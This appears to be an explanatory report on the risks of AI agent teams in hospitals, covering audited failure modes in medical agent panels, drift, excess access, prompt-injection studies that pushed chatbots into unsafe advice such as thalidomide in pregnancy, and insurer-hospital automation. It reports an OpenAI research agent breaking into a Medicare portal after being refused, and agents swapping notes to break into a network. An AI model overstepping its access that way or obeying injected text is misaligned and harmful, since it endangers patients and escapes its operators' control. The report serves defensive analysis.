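- **HealthcareAgent** makes a preliminary analysis, which other agents check for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.
- **MDAgents** gives simple cases to one agent and harder ones to a group or several teams.
- **ReConcile** has no coordinator. Its agents read one another's answers, then vote, with more confident votes counting for more.

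The researchers drew 100 questions from each of six datasets. Three contain text, such as licensing exam questions and questions about research abstracts, and three contain pathology images or radiology scans. Each system answered every question with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. The 14,400 audited cases are 600 questions run 24 times each, so they represent far fewer than 14,400 patients. All agents in a run used the same model, which helps isolate the effect of the system's design but also makes shared mistakes more likely.

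To decide what to look for, the team produced 3,600 logs of agents at work. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts grouped the labels into ten types of failure. Two experts then independently checked another 360 logs and found no further types. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

For the main audit, a separate agent running on Gemini-3-Flash read the discussions at fixed points and decided whether a particular failure had occurred, without intervening. To validate this auditor, Zhu and colleagues selected 400 of its decisions, 20 positive and 20 negative for each type of failure. Three clinical experts judged the same cases without seeing the auditor's answers, and the majority view counted as correct.

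The auditor's F1 score was 0.845, but most of the errors the experts found were false alarms. They rejected the auditor's finding in 48 of the 200 steps it had flagged, and found failures in only 6 of the 200 it had cleared. The published failure rates are therefore probably too high for several categories. The experts also often disagreed with each other about the subtler failures.

Gemini-3-Flash ran the auditor and was also one of the models under audit. In the image cases, the auditor found unsupported observations in about 8% of Gemini's cases, 15% of GPT-5.2's, 34% of GLM-4.6V's and 58% of Qwen-3VL's. Gemini may read images better, but an auditor running on the same model could also misread an image in the same way and accept the mistake. The audit therefore shares some of the panels' lack of independence.

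### What the auditor found

| Failure | What happens | Share of cases | Flags confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | An agent reports something that the image or text does not show | 16.63% | 13 of 20 |
| Neglected input | An agent answers without using the image or other required data | 4.59% | 17 of 20 |
| Wrong specialties | The assigned roles don't fit the task | 22.71% | 19 of 20 |
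| Inactive specialist knowledge | An agent with a specialist role gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% | 12 of 20 |
| Repeated initial view | An agent restates an earlier view without adding or correcting anything | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
| Unresolved conflict | Incompatible claims remain after discussion | 9.33% | 14 of 20 |
| Authority bias | The final step favors a role label or an impressive style over the evidence | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
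| Self-contradiction | The conclusion changes between rounds without new information | 18.53% | 16 of 20 |
| Neglected contradiction | The final step combines matching answers that have incompatible reasons | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| Suppressed minority view | A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |

The rates have different denominators because not every system has every step. The self-contradiction rate, for example, covers only 545 cases because most discussions ended before there was a second conclusion to compare.

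The 98.42% figure includes every case in which the auditor found repetition at least once. The rate for individual steps was 86.89%. So when a second agent agreed, it had usually added nothing to the first agent's argument. But repeating a correct answer does no harm, and with the three strongest text models, all six systems answered at least 90% of the licensing exam questions correctly. The high rate of repetition therefore doesn't mean that nearly every discussion failed.

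One discussion shows how repetition can preserve a mistake. The agents were asked about a study comparing ultrasound guidance with anatomical landmarks at the jugular vein. Both methods worked equally well in the 188 patients whose vein visibly widened as they breathed, and ultrasound was better only in the other 52. The correct answer was "maybe", but the first agents treated the benefit in the smaller group as if it answered the whole question. The reviewing agent, in the role of a radiologist, kept repeating the contrast between the groups without identifying the error.

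Specialist roles often added little too. The auditor found that agents failed to use their specialist knowledge in about 15% of MAC's cases and 91% of HealthcareAgent's. The overall rate was 42.73%, but this is uncertain because the experts confirmed only 12 of 20 flags in this category. Some examples are clear, though. An internal medicine agent described a tissue specimen as reddish and moist without assessing it for bleeding or examining its blood vessels. For a microscope slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

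An earlier version of the study gave a much higher rate for suppressed minority views, and other papers still cite it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) quotes it as 24% to 38% of cases. The current rate, 5.11%, covers all audited cases, including those in which the agents never disagreed, so there was no minority view to suppress. The rate was 17% to 19% when systems merged opinions or made a decision in the second and third rounds. To learn what happens to a correct objection, a hospital would need a rate for only the cases in which an agent raised one.

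### How a panel reaches the wrong answer

In one case, the agents had to answer a multiple-choice question about a pathology image. The first error was in the description of the image, before any agent had chosen a wrong answer:

1. The audited agent mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a surgical scene. It still chose the correct answer, A.
2. Its description became part of the discussion that the other agents read.
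3. The agents built on this description, and the discussion moved further from what the image showed.
4. They ended up agreeing unanimously on answer B, which was wrong.

A test that scored only the first agent's choice would have marked it correct, and a doctor who saw only the result would have seen a unanimous panel. Comparing the description with the image would have exposed the mistake at the first step. Further discussion made things worse because the agents were discussing a scene that didn't exist. In such cases, Zhu and colleagues recommend correcting the facts and rerunning the system.

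Role labels caused a different problem in a case about a pelvic CT scan. Two specialist agents still favored answer A in the second round, but the agent that merged the opinions chose B because the agent labeled as a radiologist had chosen it. A real radiologist's training would justify giving their view of the scan extra weight, but this agent ran on the same model as the others, so its label alone was a poor reason to trust it more.

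Following the majority would not have been a safe rule either. In a brain scan case, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Two other agents read them as normal, and the final report used their reading. In both cases, the system needed to check the scan again but relied on a shortcut instead.

Agents can choose the same answer for conflicting reasons. In another case, three specialist agents chose the same option about lymph nodes but used incompatible rules for staging the cancer, and the coordinating agent dismissed the differences as terminology. This may not matter on an exam if the option is right, but a doctor in a hospital might use the same reasoning to choose the next test or treatment, and then it would matter which rule was correct.

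### Why the rates rise in later rounds

Authority bias, unresolved conflicts and neglected contradictions were all more common in later rounds. When agents merged the panel's opinions, the auditor found authority bias in 35.30% of checks in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. In MedAgents, unresolved conflicts rose from 4.7% at the first review to 76.4% in the second round of analysis and 82.2% in the third. Neglected contradictions rose from 3.39% to 69.79% when agents merged opinions.

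These numbers are not enough to show that longer discussions make agents more deferential. The first-round rates rest on 4,802 checks of merged opinions, the second-round rates on 310 and the third-round rates on only 96. Systems such as MedAgents stop when their agents agree, so the later rounds contain mainly cases still in dispute, which are probably harder. To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of difficulty, researchers would have to follow the same disputed cases from the first round to the last.

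When the agents in these systems failed to agree quickly, they seldom settled the dispute in later rounds by going back to the evidence. A hospital could therefore treat a third round as a reason to involve a doctor, whatever answer the agents eventually give.

### When discussion helps

Discussion between agents sometimes works as its designers intended. One question was about a study of intubation (placing a breathing tube) in a helicopter. A reviewing agent pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to justify dismissing the two tubes that had gone into the esophagus. It also raised how long the procedure took and whether the study had measured difficulties other than failed intubation. The review changed the course of the discussion by bringing in details that the earlier analysis had overlooked.

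The multi-agent systems were more accurate than a single model in 57 of 144 comparisons, equally accurate in 17 and less accurate in 70. Each comparison used only about 100 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance. But on the hardest text questions, the systems scored higher in 13 comparisons and lower in 6. With Gemini-3-Flash, all six systems scored between 69% and 73%, compared with 66% for the single model.

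As in other comparisons with a single model, these gains may come from extra computing rather than from the discussion. The adversarial team did poorly on rare diseases, so making agents argue isn't a reliable remedy for false consensus.

The helicopter example suggests that a more useful test of a second opinion is whether the second agent went back to the source and found something new. An agent that independently measures a lesion on the scan adds evidence even if it reaches the same diagnosis, but one that only reads and approves the first agent's description adds very little.

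### From exam questions to hospital wards

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets simplify medicine. The questions leave out how a patient's condition develops over time, new test results, patients' preferences, local working practices and conversations among staff. The ten types of failure come from six systems, and agents that search records, order tests or work with doctors may fail in other ways.

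Some of these differences could make false consensus less of a problem in hospitals. A new blood test can lead the agents to drop a mistaken conclusion they had agreed on, and a nurse can tell the system that its description doesn't match the patient. The benchmark also required agents to choose from several fixed answers, while a hospital system could report that the evidence is unclear and recommend another scan. The hospital system's agents could run on different models or receive different parts of the record, though the research on shared mistakes suggests that changing models alone may not help much.

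Agreement could also be less reliable in hospitals than on exams for other reasons. An exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, but a hospital record may be incomplete or wrong, and every agent that reads it may be misled in the same way. A ward also has no answer key, so a unanimous mistake can go unnoticed until the patient fails to improve. The findings about debate don't apply to administrative agents, which don't hold simulated consultations. The pathology case applies more widely, because any system that passes along one agent's description without the original image or document can spread the same kind of error.

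The exact percentages are therefore a poor forecast for any hospital. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, because they arise from shared models, shared summaries and final steps that don't check the source. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat even unanimous recommendations as hypotheses that need human validation. They also recommend showing clinicians how each agent voted, why any agent dissented, what evidence supports each claim and which answers changed between rounds.

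Before relying on agreement between agents, a hospital could run the panel on past cases with confirmed diagnoses and compare the accuracy of its unanimous answers with a single agent's accuracy on those same cases. The cases have to be the same because agents tend to agree on easy ones, where a single agent would also do well. If the unanimous answers are no more accurate, the panel's agreement is not a reason to skip a doctor's review.

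## What can go wrong when agents act in a hospital that keeps changing?

A test on past cases measures how well an agent system worked at the time of the test. Hospitals and agents both keep changing afterwards, so a system that passed can start making mistakes that nobody saw during approval. A change in performance after approval, caused by changes in the system's model, data or surroundings, is called drift. If agents can also write to the health record, staff or other agents can later take an old mistake as evidence. The more access an agent has, the more damage a mistake or an outside attacker can do.

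The evidence on these problems comes mainly from simulations, which measured how easily false or malicious text misleads language models, and from official documents about two security incidents. Neither incident involved a hospital multi-agent system, and the simulations don't measure how often real patients are harmed.

### Four kinds of change

Drift can come from a new model, an agent's growing memory, a change in the hospital's patients or drugs, or a new permission. Each cause needs a different check. The hospital examples here are invented.

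Many agents run on a language model that another company hosts, so a vendor can replace the model without anyone at the hospital installing anything. Suppose one agent summarizes patients' records and a second drafts prescriptions from the summaries. The old model always listed the drugs a patient had stopped taking and why. The new one writes shorter, clearer summaries and leaves those drugs out. The prescribing agent, which hasn't changed, then suggests a blood-pressure drug that made the patient's throat swell a month earlier.

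A better test score for the new model wouldn't rule this out, since the best-scoring models made a poor team in the Stanford study. Overall accuracy can also hide new errors. If the old version gets 180 of 200 saved cases right and the new one gets 182, the new version may have fixed 14 cases and broken 12. Before the switch, a hospital should therefore run the whole chain on the same cases with both versions and read the cases where the answer changed. To do this, regardless of the legal rules on updates, it needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce new models in advance and keep the old one running for a while.

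Retesting can miss rare errors unless the test is large. A system that makes a dangerous error in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 test cases without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hospital with 1,000 cases a month could therefore find no dangerous errors in a 100-case test and still have up to about 30 a month in practice. It would have to look for those in daily use.

Memory can change an agent's behavior even if the model stays the same. Suppose a monitoring agent on a kidney ward records how staff respond to its alerts. Many patients there have low blood pressure after dialysis, so the nurses expect it and dismiss the alerts. After two months, the agent's memory contains a note that nurses on this ward don't want these alerts. Then a patient's blood pressure falls after dialysis because of internal bleeding, and the agent raises no alert.

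The hospital should test the agent with a copy of the memory it uses, because a test with an empty memory would miss this problem. Each stored item also needs a date, a source and an expiry, and staff need a way to read and delete it. Regularly erasing the whole memory would be simpler, but the agent would lose useful facts, such as that a patient needs an interpreter.

An agent that hasn't changed can start making errors when the hospital changes. Suppose an agent that calculates injection volumes works from a stored copy of the pharmacy's drug list. The pharmacy switches to a supplier whose vials contain 20 milligrams per milliliter instead of 10. For a dose of 100 milligrams, the agent still specifies 10 milliliters, so the patient gets 200 milligrams. The agent should read the pharmacy's current list before each calculation and stop if the list is unavailable.

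Changes in the mix of patients are harder to notice because nobody announces them. If the hospital opens a cancer unit, a sepsis system tested on other patients will be used on people whose chemotherapy has lowered their white-cell counts, so they may not show the high count that is a common sign of infection. A small new group barely affects the system's average performance, so the hospital would have to count missed cases separately for each ward or type of patient to detect the problem.

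New permissions can make a previously harmless action dangerous. Suppose an agent can move and cancel appointments, and a software update also lets its account cancel the orders attached to them. A patient calls to postpone a lung scan. The agent cancels the appointment, as it always has, but this time the cancellation also removes the doctor's order. Nobody rebooks the scan, and the patient learns of a cancer months late. The hospital could prevent this by blocking every new function until someone has tested the agent with it.

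### How a mistake becomes evidence

Agents that both read and write the health record can form a feedback loop, in which one agent's error becomes another's source. In Borkowski and Ben-Ari's sepsis design, for example, a documentation agent updates the record and a data agent collects information for the other agents. An invented case shows how an error could pass between them:

1. A doctor writes that a patient's breathlessness might be heart failure and orders a heart scan.
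2. The documentation agent shortens this to "heart failure" in its summary.
3. The scan is normal, but nobody corrects the summary.
4. Months later the patient returns with sepsis. The data agent finds the diagnosis, and the treatment agent suggests less fluid than the patient needs, because extra fluid can be dangerous in heart failure.
5. The documentation agent records "sepsis with known heart failure, fluids restricted".

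The record now contains two notes and a treatment decision that all seem to support the diagnosis, but they come from one misread sentence.

An agent that counts copies of a note as separate evidence can greatly overestimate the probability of a diagnosis. Suppose 20% of similar patients have heart failure, and a note naming the diagnosis is three times as likely to appear for a patient who has it as for one who doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, each independent note multiplies the odds by three. The odds start at 1 to 4, so one note raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. An agent that treats three copies of that note as independent would reach 27 to 4, or 87%, although the correct probability is still 43% because the copies add no information.

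Doctors also copy old text into new notes, so the problem is older than AI. Agents could make it worse by writing more text and reusing it without anyone rechecking the patient.

Several experiments have measured how readily models accept false information in what they read. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and collaborators. They analyzed more than a million prompts across nine language models and found that the models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. In an earlier experiment, described in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, researchers put one made-up disease, symptom or test into each fictional patient case. The chatbots often repeated the invented term and then confidently explained a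 condition that doesn't exist.

In that experiment, the highest rate of such errors without safeguards was 83%, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A one-line warning in the prompt cut the errors sharply but didn't eliminate them. The researchers planted the false details themselves, so the results don't show how many errors a hospital's own records contain. The experiment also tested only a model's answer to a prompt, which is one part of the loop. To measure the whole loop, researchers would have to save the answer in a record and see what later agents do with it.

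Some hospitals already use AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note for the patient's record. Policy Options (2026) reports trials at several Ontario hospitals, including in the emergency department at Sunnybrook in Toronto, where the hospital and Microsoft expect a scribe to save about seven minutes per visit. A small mistake in a scribe's note could mislead any agent that reads it later, even if the hospital bought the scribe and the agent years apart.

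The main safeguard is a record of where information came from. Each entry should show which person, device or agent wrote it and when, which source it used, and whether a clinician confirmed it. An agent that finds "known heart failure" could then trace it to the doctor's question and find the normal scan. Corrections also have to reach every summary that repeated the mistake. The record won't help much if clinicians confirm entries without reading them, because their confirmation would make an agent's error look more reliable.

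### Too much access

An agent has excess access if it can see or do more than its task requires. Hospitals usually designed their software accounts for people, so an agent that uses one is likely to have excess access. A doctor's account may allow access to thousands of records because the hospital assumes the doctor will open only a few. An agent using the same account could quickly open all of them.

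In the Imprivata survey mentioned earlier, 35% of organizations ran agents in clinical workflows under delegated clinical identity, where the agent uses a clinician's access. Another 46% combined this with service accounts, which are set up separately for software, and 16% used service accounts alone. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, argues that a valid login, which establishes who is asking, shouldn't be enough to determine what an agent may do. Shared accounts can also make mistakes harder to investigate, because the log may show a doctor's name beside an action the doctor never took.

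Brinsa also points out that the survey's most alarming figure, 72%, is the share of respondents who said AI tools or agents went live without formal IT approval "at least occasionally", not the share of deployments that were unapproved. The survey report doesn't describe how respondents were recruited or how many people declined. Even so, the 72% contrasts with the 86% who were fairly confident that they could fully control their agents' actions. This matters to hospitals because they can't retest an agent after a change, or remove its access, if the IT department doesn't know that the agent exists.

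Each agent should therefore have its own identity, with narrow permissions that expire. Brinsa would require separate permissions for reading a record and amending it, and for preparing a prior-authorization request and submitting it. Sean Kelly of Imprivata told Bettelheim that an agent should be able to do a task only for a specified time. This is sensible advice despite the company's commercial interest, but access could expire partway through a task. If an agent has canceled an appointment but not yet booked the new one, the patient is left without an appointment. The system needs a way to finish such a task or undo it.

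In a multi-agent system, narrow permissions for each agent aren't enough to restrict access to data. Suppose a hospital's patient-message agent can't open health records but can send requests to a records agent that can. If the records agent answers every request from inside the system, the patient-message agent can get the records through it. The records agent should check who made the original request and for which patient, not just which agent passed it on.

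### The Ontario transcription bot

On September 23, 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss patients with liver disease. A transcription tool, Otter.ai, joined without notice and recorded the meeting. It then automatically emailed a summary and access to the transcript to a list of 65 people. The transcript covered seven patients and included their names, diagnoses and treatment.

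*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, explains how this happened, based on the hospital's own report. The Otter.ai account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organizer never removed him from the invitation. In September 2024 he installed the tool, which the hospital had never approved, on his own device, and it found the meeting link in his personal calendar.

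Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have made the request itself.

The hospital then blocked such tools for people on its premises. That might not have prevented the original breach, because the bot came through the personal account of someone who no longer worked there. Two of the commissioner's recommendations address the cause more directly. One is an audit to ensure that departing staff immediately lose all access, including calendar invitations. The other is a virtual lobby where the meeting's host must admit each participant.

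In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa treats the bot as the doctor's AI agent, which attended a meeting he did not attend. But the bot was a single tool, and no other agent used its output. The case is good evidence that an unapproved tool with leftover access can expose patients' information without an attack or a malfunction, but it does not show whether agents drift or mislead one another.

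### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an agent should treat only as data but follows instead of the developer's instructions, as *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains. An attacker can enter the text directly or hide it in material that the agent will read. Hospital agents may read referral letters, patients' messages and web pages, all of which come from outside the hospital.

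The attack can be harder to notice when agents pass information to each other. If one agent reads a manipulated letter and passes on only its conclusion, the next agent receives an ordinary-looking recommendation and never sees the malicious text. The damage depends on what the agents are allowed to do. An agent that can only draft a summary might mislead a doctor, but one that can send records or order drugs could cause harm before anyone checks its work.

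Lee, Jun and colleagues tested how often prompt injection changes a chatbot's medical advice in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). They simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot in 12 scenarios. Some involved a useless remedy, such as red ginseng for diabetes, and others a dangerous drug, such as thalidomide in pregnancy, which can cause severe birth defects. On each of three smaller commercial models, they ran every scenario three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations.

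Every conversation had six turns. In the attacked conversations, the researchers added the malicious text at the third turn and counted an attack as successful if the model gave unsafe advice at the fourth. They also checked whether the model still gave unsafe advice at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

| Model | Unsafe advice at the fourth turn | Unsafe advice still present at the sixth turn |
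|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an injection, the models gave unsafe advice at the fourth turn in only 4 of 108 conversations, so the malicious text caused most of the failures. The study also reports that injections succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations (91.7%) for the most dangerous scenarios. But it lists five such scenarios, which would make 45 conversations, so the numbers for the two highest levels of harm may be swapped. Correcting this would change the rate by less than two percentage points.

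Lee and colleagues then tried a refined attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None recommended it without the attack.

These numbers are success rates for an attacker who can already alter the conversation, and they don't measure how often attacks happen. No clinician was there to question the advice. The models were chatbots, so the study didn't test whether one hospital agent would pass the bad advice to another. All six models are old by late 2026, and Lee and colleagues warn that later updates may change how vulnerable a model is.

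Updating a model could make it more or less resistant to attacks. Claude-3-haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the newer and larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually gave in. The attacks were different, so the two models can't be compared fairly, but these results are a good reason to repeat security tests after an update rather than assume the new model will refuse everything the old one did.

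Lee and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, including checking inputs, monitoring outputs and using more than one model for verification. A second model may add less protection than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. A fixed rule in the prescribing software that blocks thalidomide for pregnant patients would be more dependable for this danger, because it applies regardless of the text in a letter. For dangers that no rule covers, a hospital can keep agents that read outside material from taking high-risk actions.

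### The Medicare portal

An agent can also exceed its limits without an attacker. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from emails and messages released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program.

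According to OpenAI's notification to the government, the agent got the server to carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient-level records or personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal is an old system that normally provides aggregated data to researchers, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

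Discovery took much longer than the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing its agents' past activity. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents, but it did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The public account therefore depends heavily on statements by OpenAI and officials.

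The incident matters to hospitals because the agent had an ordinary research task and nobody told it to break in. When the portal refused its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal. Telling an agent to stay within approved data would therefore be weak protection if the software enforcing that limit has a flaw. But this agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so its behavior is poor evidence of how often a commercial hospital agent would do the same. The agent also took nothing from a hospital, and the published account concerns one agent, not a team.

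Evidence from outside healthcare shows agents working together. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), OpenAI reported that more than one agent took part and that in at least one case agents swapped notes on how to get into the company's network. The test was meant to measure the models' maximum cyber capability (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), so it can't predict how scheduling agents would behave, but it gives hospitals a reason to check whether agents they believe to be separate can reach one another through shared files, messages or the health record.

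For both problems, the hospital needs controls outside the agents. The network should block connections that an agent doesn't need, and each system should keep its own log of what the agent did there. Somebody also has to read those logs promptly. In the Medicare case, the government learned of the break-in nearly twelve weeks later, from the company whose agent had caused it.

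## What happens when hospitals and insurers both use agents?

Hospitals and insurers use AI to handle the same paperwork, but with conflicting goals. A hospital wants insurers to approve and pay for its treatments, while an insurer wants to avoid paying for care it considers unnecessary. Even when each side's software does its own job well, the overall process can cost more and keep the patient waiting.

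The evidence comes mainly from insurers' billing data, a workshop of industry leaders and a Medicare pilot in routine care. It shows that hospitals and insurers are both automating, but it rarely measures agents dealing directly with one another.

### One request, from order to appeal

Prior authorization is the approval a hospital must get from an insurer before the insurer will pay for a treatment. Suppose a doctor orders 18 sessions of physical therapy for a patient, but the insurer's guideline supports only 12. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) uses a similar example and describes the tools that hospitals and insurers can buy.

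| Step | What happens | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The doctor orders 18 sessions and records why | AI scribes draft the note |
| Request | The hospital sends the insurer a form and supporting records | Tools write the justification and fill in the form |
| Sorting | The insurer's software finds more sessions than the guideline supports and sends the case to a reviewer | Tools sort requests by complexity and advise reviewers |
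| Denial | The reviewer refuses the request | Insurers say that people make this decision |
| Appeal | The hospital sends more evidence, and the insurer looks again | Tools draft the hospital's appeal; automated review of appeals appears in patent filings |

Some insurers use tools that their makers describe as agents. Genzeon, which reviews requests for Medicare in New Jersey, says its agentic AI summarizes records, compares them with guidelines and sorts cases by complexity, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*. But the Peterson institute reports that only 40% of prior-authorization transactions are automated, and most of the rest involve manual work, phone calls or faxes.

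Exchanges without people on either side are rarer still. Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals, described one to TechTarget in *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Its software sends radiology requests to one national insurer and gets an answer within an hour. Ensemble reports a 92% success rate but has not yet expanded the exchange beyond radiology. The description does not show that either side uses an agent, and a fixed workflow could do the same job.

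Subsidiaries of the insurer UnitedHealth Group have filed patents on technology that could write a request, approve or deny it, appeal the denial and review the appeal, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The newsletter acknowledges that the patents don't show that anyone has deployed the technology.

A more cooperative approach is to settle the request while the patient is still with the doctor. In the physical therapy example, the software would show the doctor that the insurer could approve 12 sessions immediately, and what evidence the insurer needs for the other six. The insurer Highmark and the scribe company Abridge are developing such a system, and Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, has another. Optum's own figures from a pilot of drug approvals at Cleveland Clinic show 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. The Peterson institute considers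 the current projects too narrow to scale up yet.

### Why both sides automate

A simple game shows how two sensible decisions can leave both sides worse off. The numbers in this table are invented and represent what each side gains after its costs, so higher is better.

| | Insurer doesn't automate | Insurer automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital doesn't automate** | Hospital 10, insurer 10 | Hospital 6, insurer 13 |
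| **Hospital automates** | Hospital 13, insurer 6 | Hospital 8, insurer 8 |

If the insurer doesn't automate, the hospital can raise its result from 10 to 13 by automating, perhaps because it can then appeal every denial. If the insurer does automate, the hospital gets 8 by automating and 6 otherwise. The insurer faces the same choice, so both automate and get 8, although both would have had 10 if neither had automated. If either then stopped alone, its result would fall to 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

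The table has no figure for the effect on the patient. Both systems may be working as intended, with the hospital's agent preparing a strong appeal and the insurer's agent flagging a request outside the guideline, while the patient goes another three weeks without therapy.

The result also depends on the numbers. If automation on both sides gave each of them 12, because the insurer shared its rules and the hospital sent the right evidence the first time, both would be right to automate. The example is therefore an argument against automating a dispute, not against the kind of system that Highmark and Abridge are trying to build.

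Total costs can rise even if each request becomes cheaper. The Peterson institute cites estimates that each round of submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the hospital or doctor $20 to $30, or about $70 in total. At that rate, a thousand rounds would cost $70,000. If AI cut the cost of a round by 60%, to $28, but the number of rounds tripled, the total would be $84,000, which is 20% more. With the same saving per round, the total would exceed its original level once the number of rounds grew to more than 2.5 times what it was.

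Nobody has published figures showing whether volume has grown that much. The institute's report draws on a January 2026 workshop with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies, who spoke on condition of anonymity. Several reported "bot wars", in which automated replies multiply the messages about a single request. The institute concludes that AI may make prior authorization cheaper for individual organizations but has not reduced the system's overall cost. It found no evidence that the average cost per claim falls once the price of the AI is included. The participants' accounts are useful because they come from people who run these systems, but they don't measure how common bot wars are.

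The institute also explains why faster software has a limited effect. AI can help if a request lacks a document, but not much if the doctor and the insurer disagree about the right treatment. Insurers' rules also differ widely, and although an agent can find the right rule faster, it can't make insurers agree on one. Four major US insurers together require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3% of those codes require it at all four.

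Automated appeals could still help some patients. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, patients and providers appeal only 12% of denials, but 82% of those appeals succeed, so about 10% of all denials are reversed. If automation made appeals easier to file, more denials would probably be reversed, although the success rate might fall if people already appeal their strongest cases. A hospital that appealed more often for this reason would help its patients but also add to the insurer's queue.

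### The contest over bills

After treatment, hospitals and insurers have a similar dispute over how much the insurer pays. US insurers usually pay for a hospital stay according to a diagnosis group, and additional diagnoses can move the stay into a higher-paying tier. An AI scribe records more of what the patient and doctor discuss, and a coding tool then searches the record for diagnoses to bill. The hospital may therefore receive more money for the same treatment. This can be legitimate, if earlier bills left out real conditions, or it can be upcoding (billing for more than the patient's condition or care justifies).

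In March 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* put the extra spending at about $2.3 billion. The estimate is based on *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the association's data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. The researchers examined hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025 to find hospitals where billed complexity rose faster than treatment.

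| Measure | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex admissions, 10% of hospitals with the biggest increase | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex admissions, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Maternity admissions coded with anemia from blood loss, hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Maternity admissions with a transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Maternity admissions coded with this anemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |

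Anemia diagnoses tripled at the hospitals in the third row, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association objects in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many such patients with iron or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. His objection to the claims data is fair, but it is less convincing against an audit in which one insurer checked maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. However, the insurer had a financial interest in the result, and the audit covered one outlier.

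The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes the growth in complex billing to an aging population, more chronic disease, changes in coding guidelines and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. These trends probably explain some of the general rise, but they don't readily explain why a tenth of hospitals changed so much faster than the rest. Those hospitals started below the others and finished above them, so catching up on diagnoses they used to omit may explain only part of their rise. Selecting the hospitals whose complex billing grew fastest also exaggerates the contrast.

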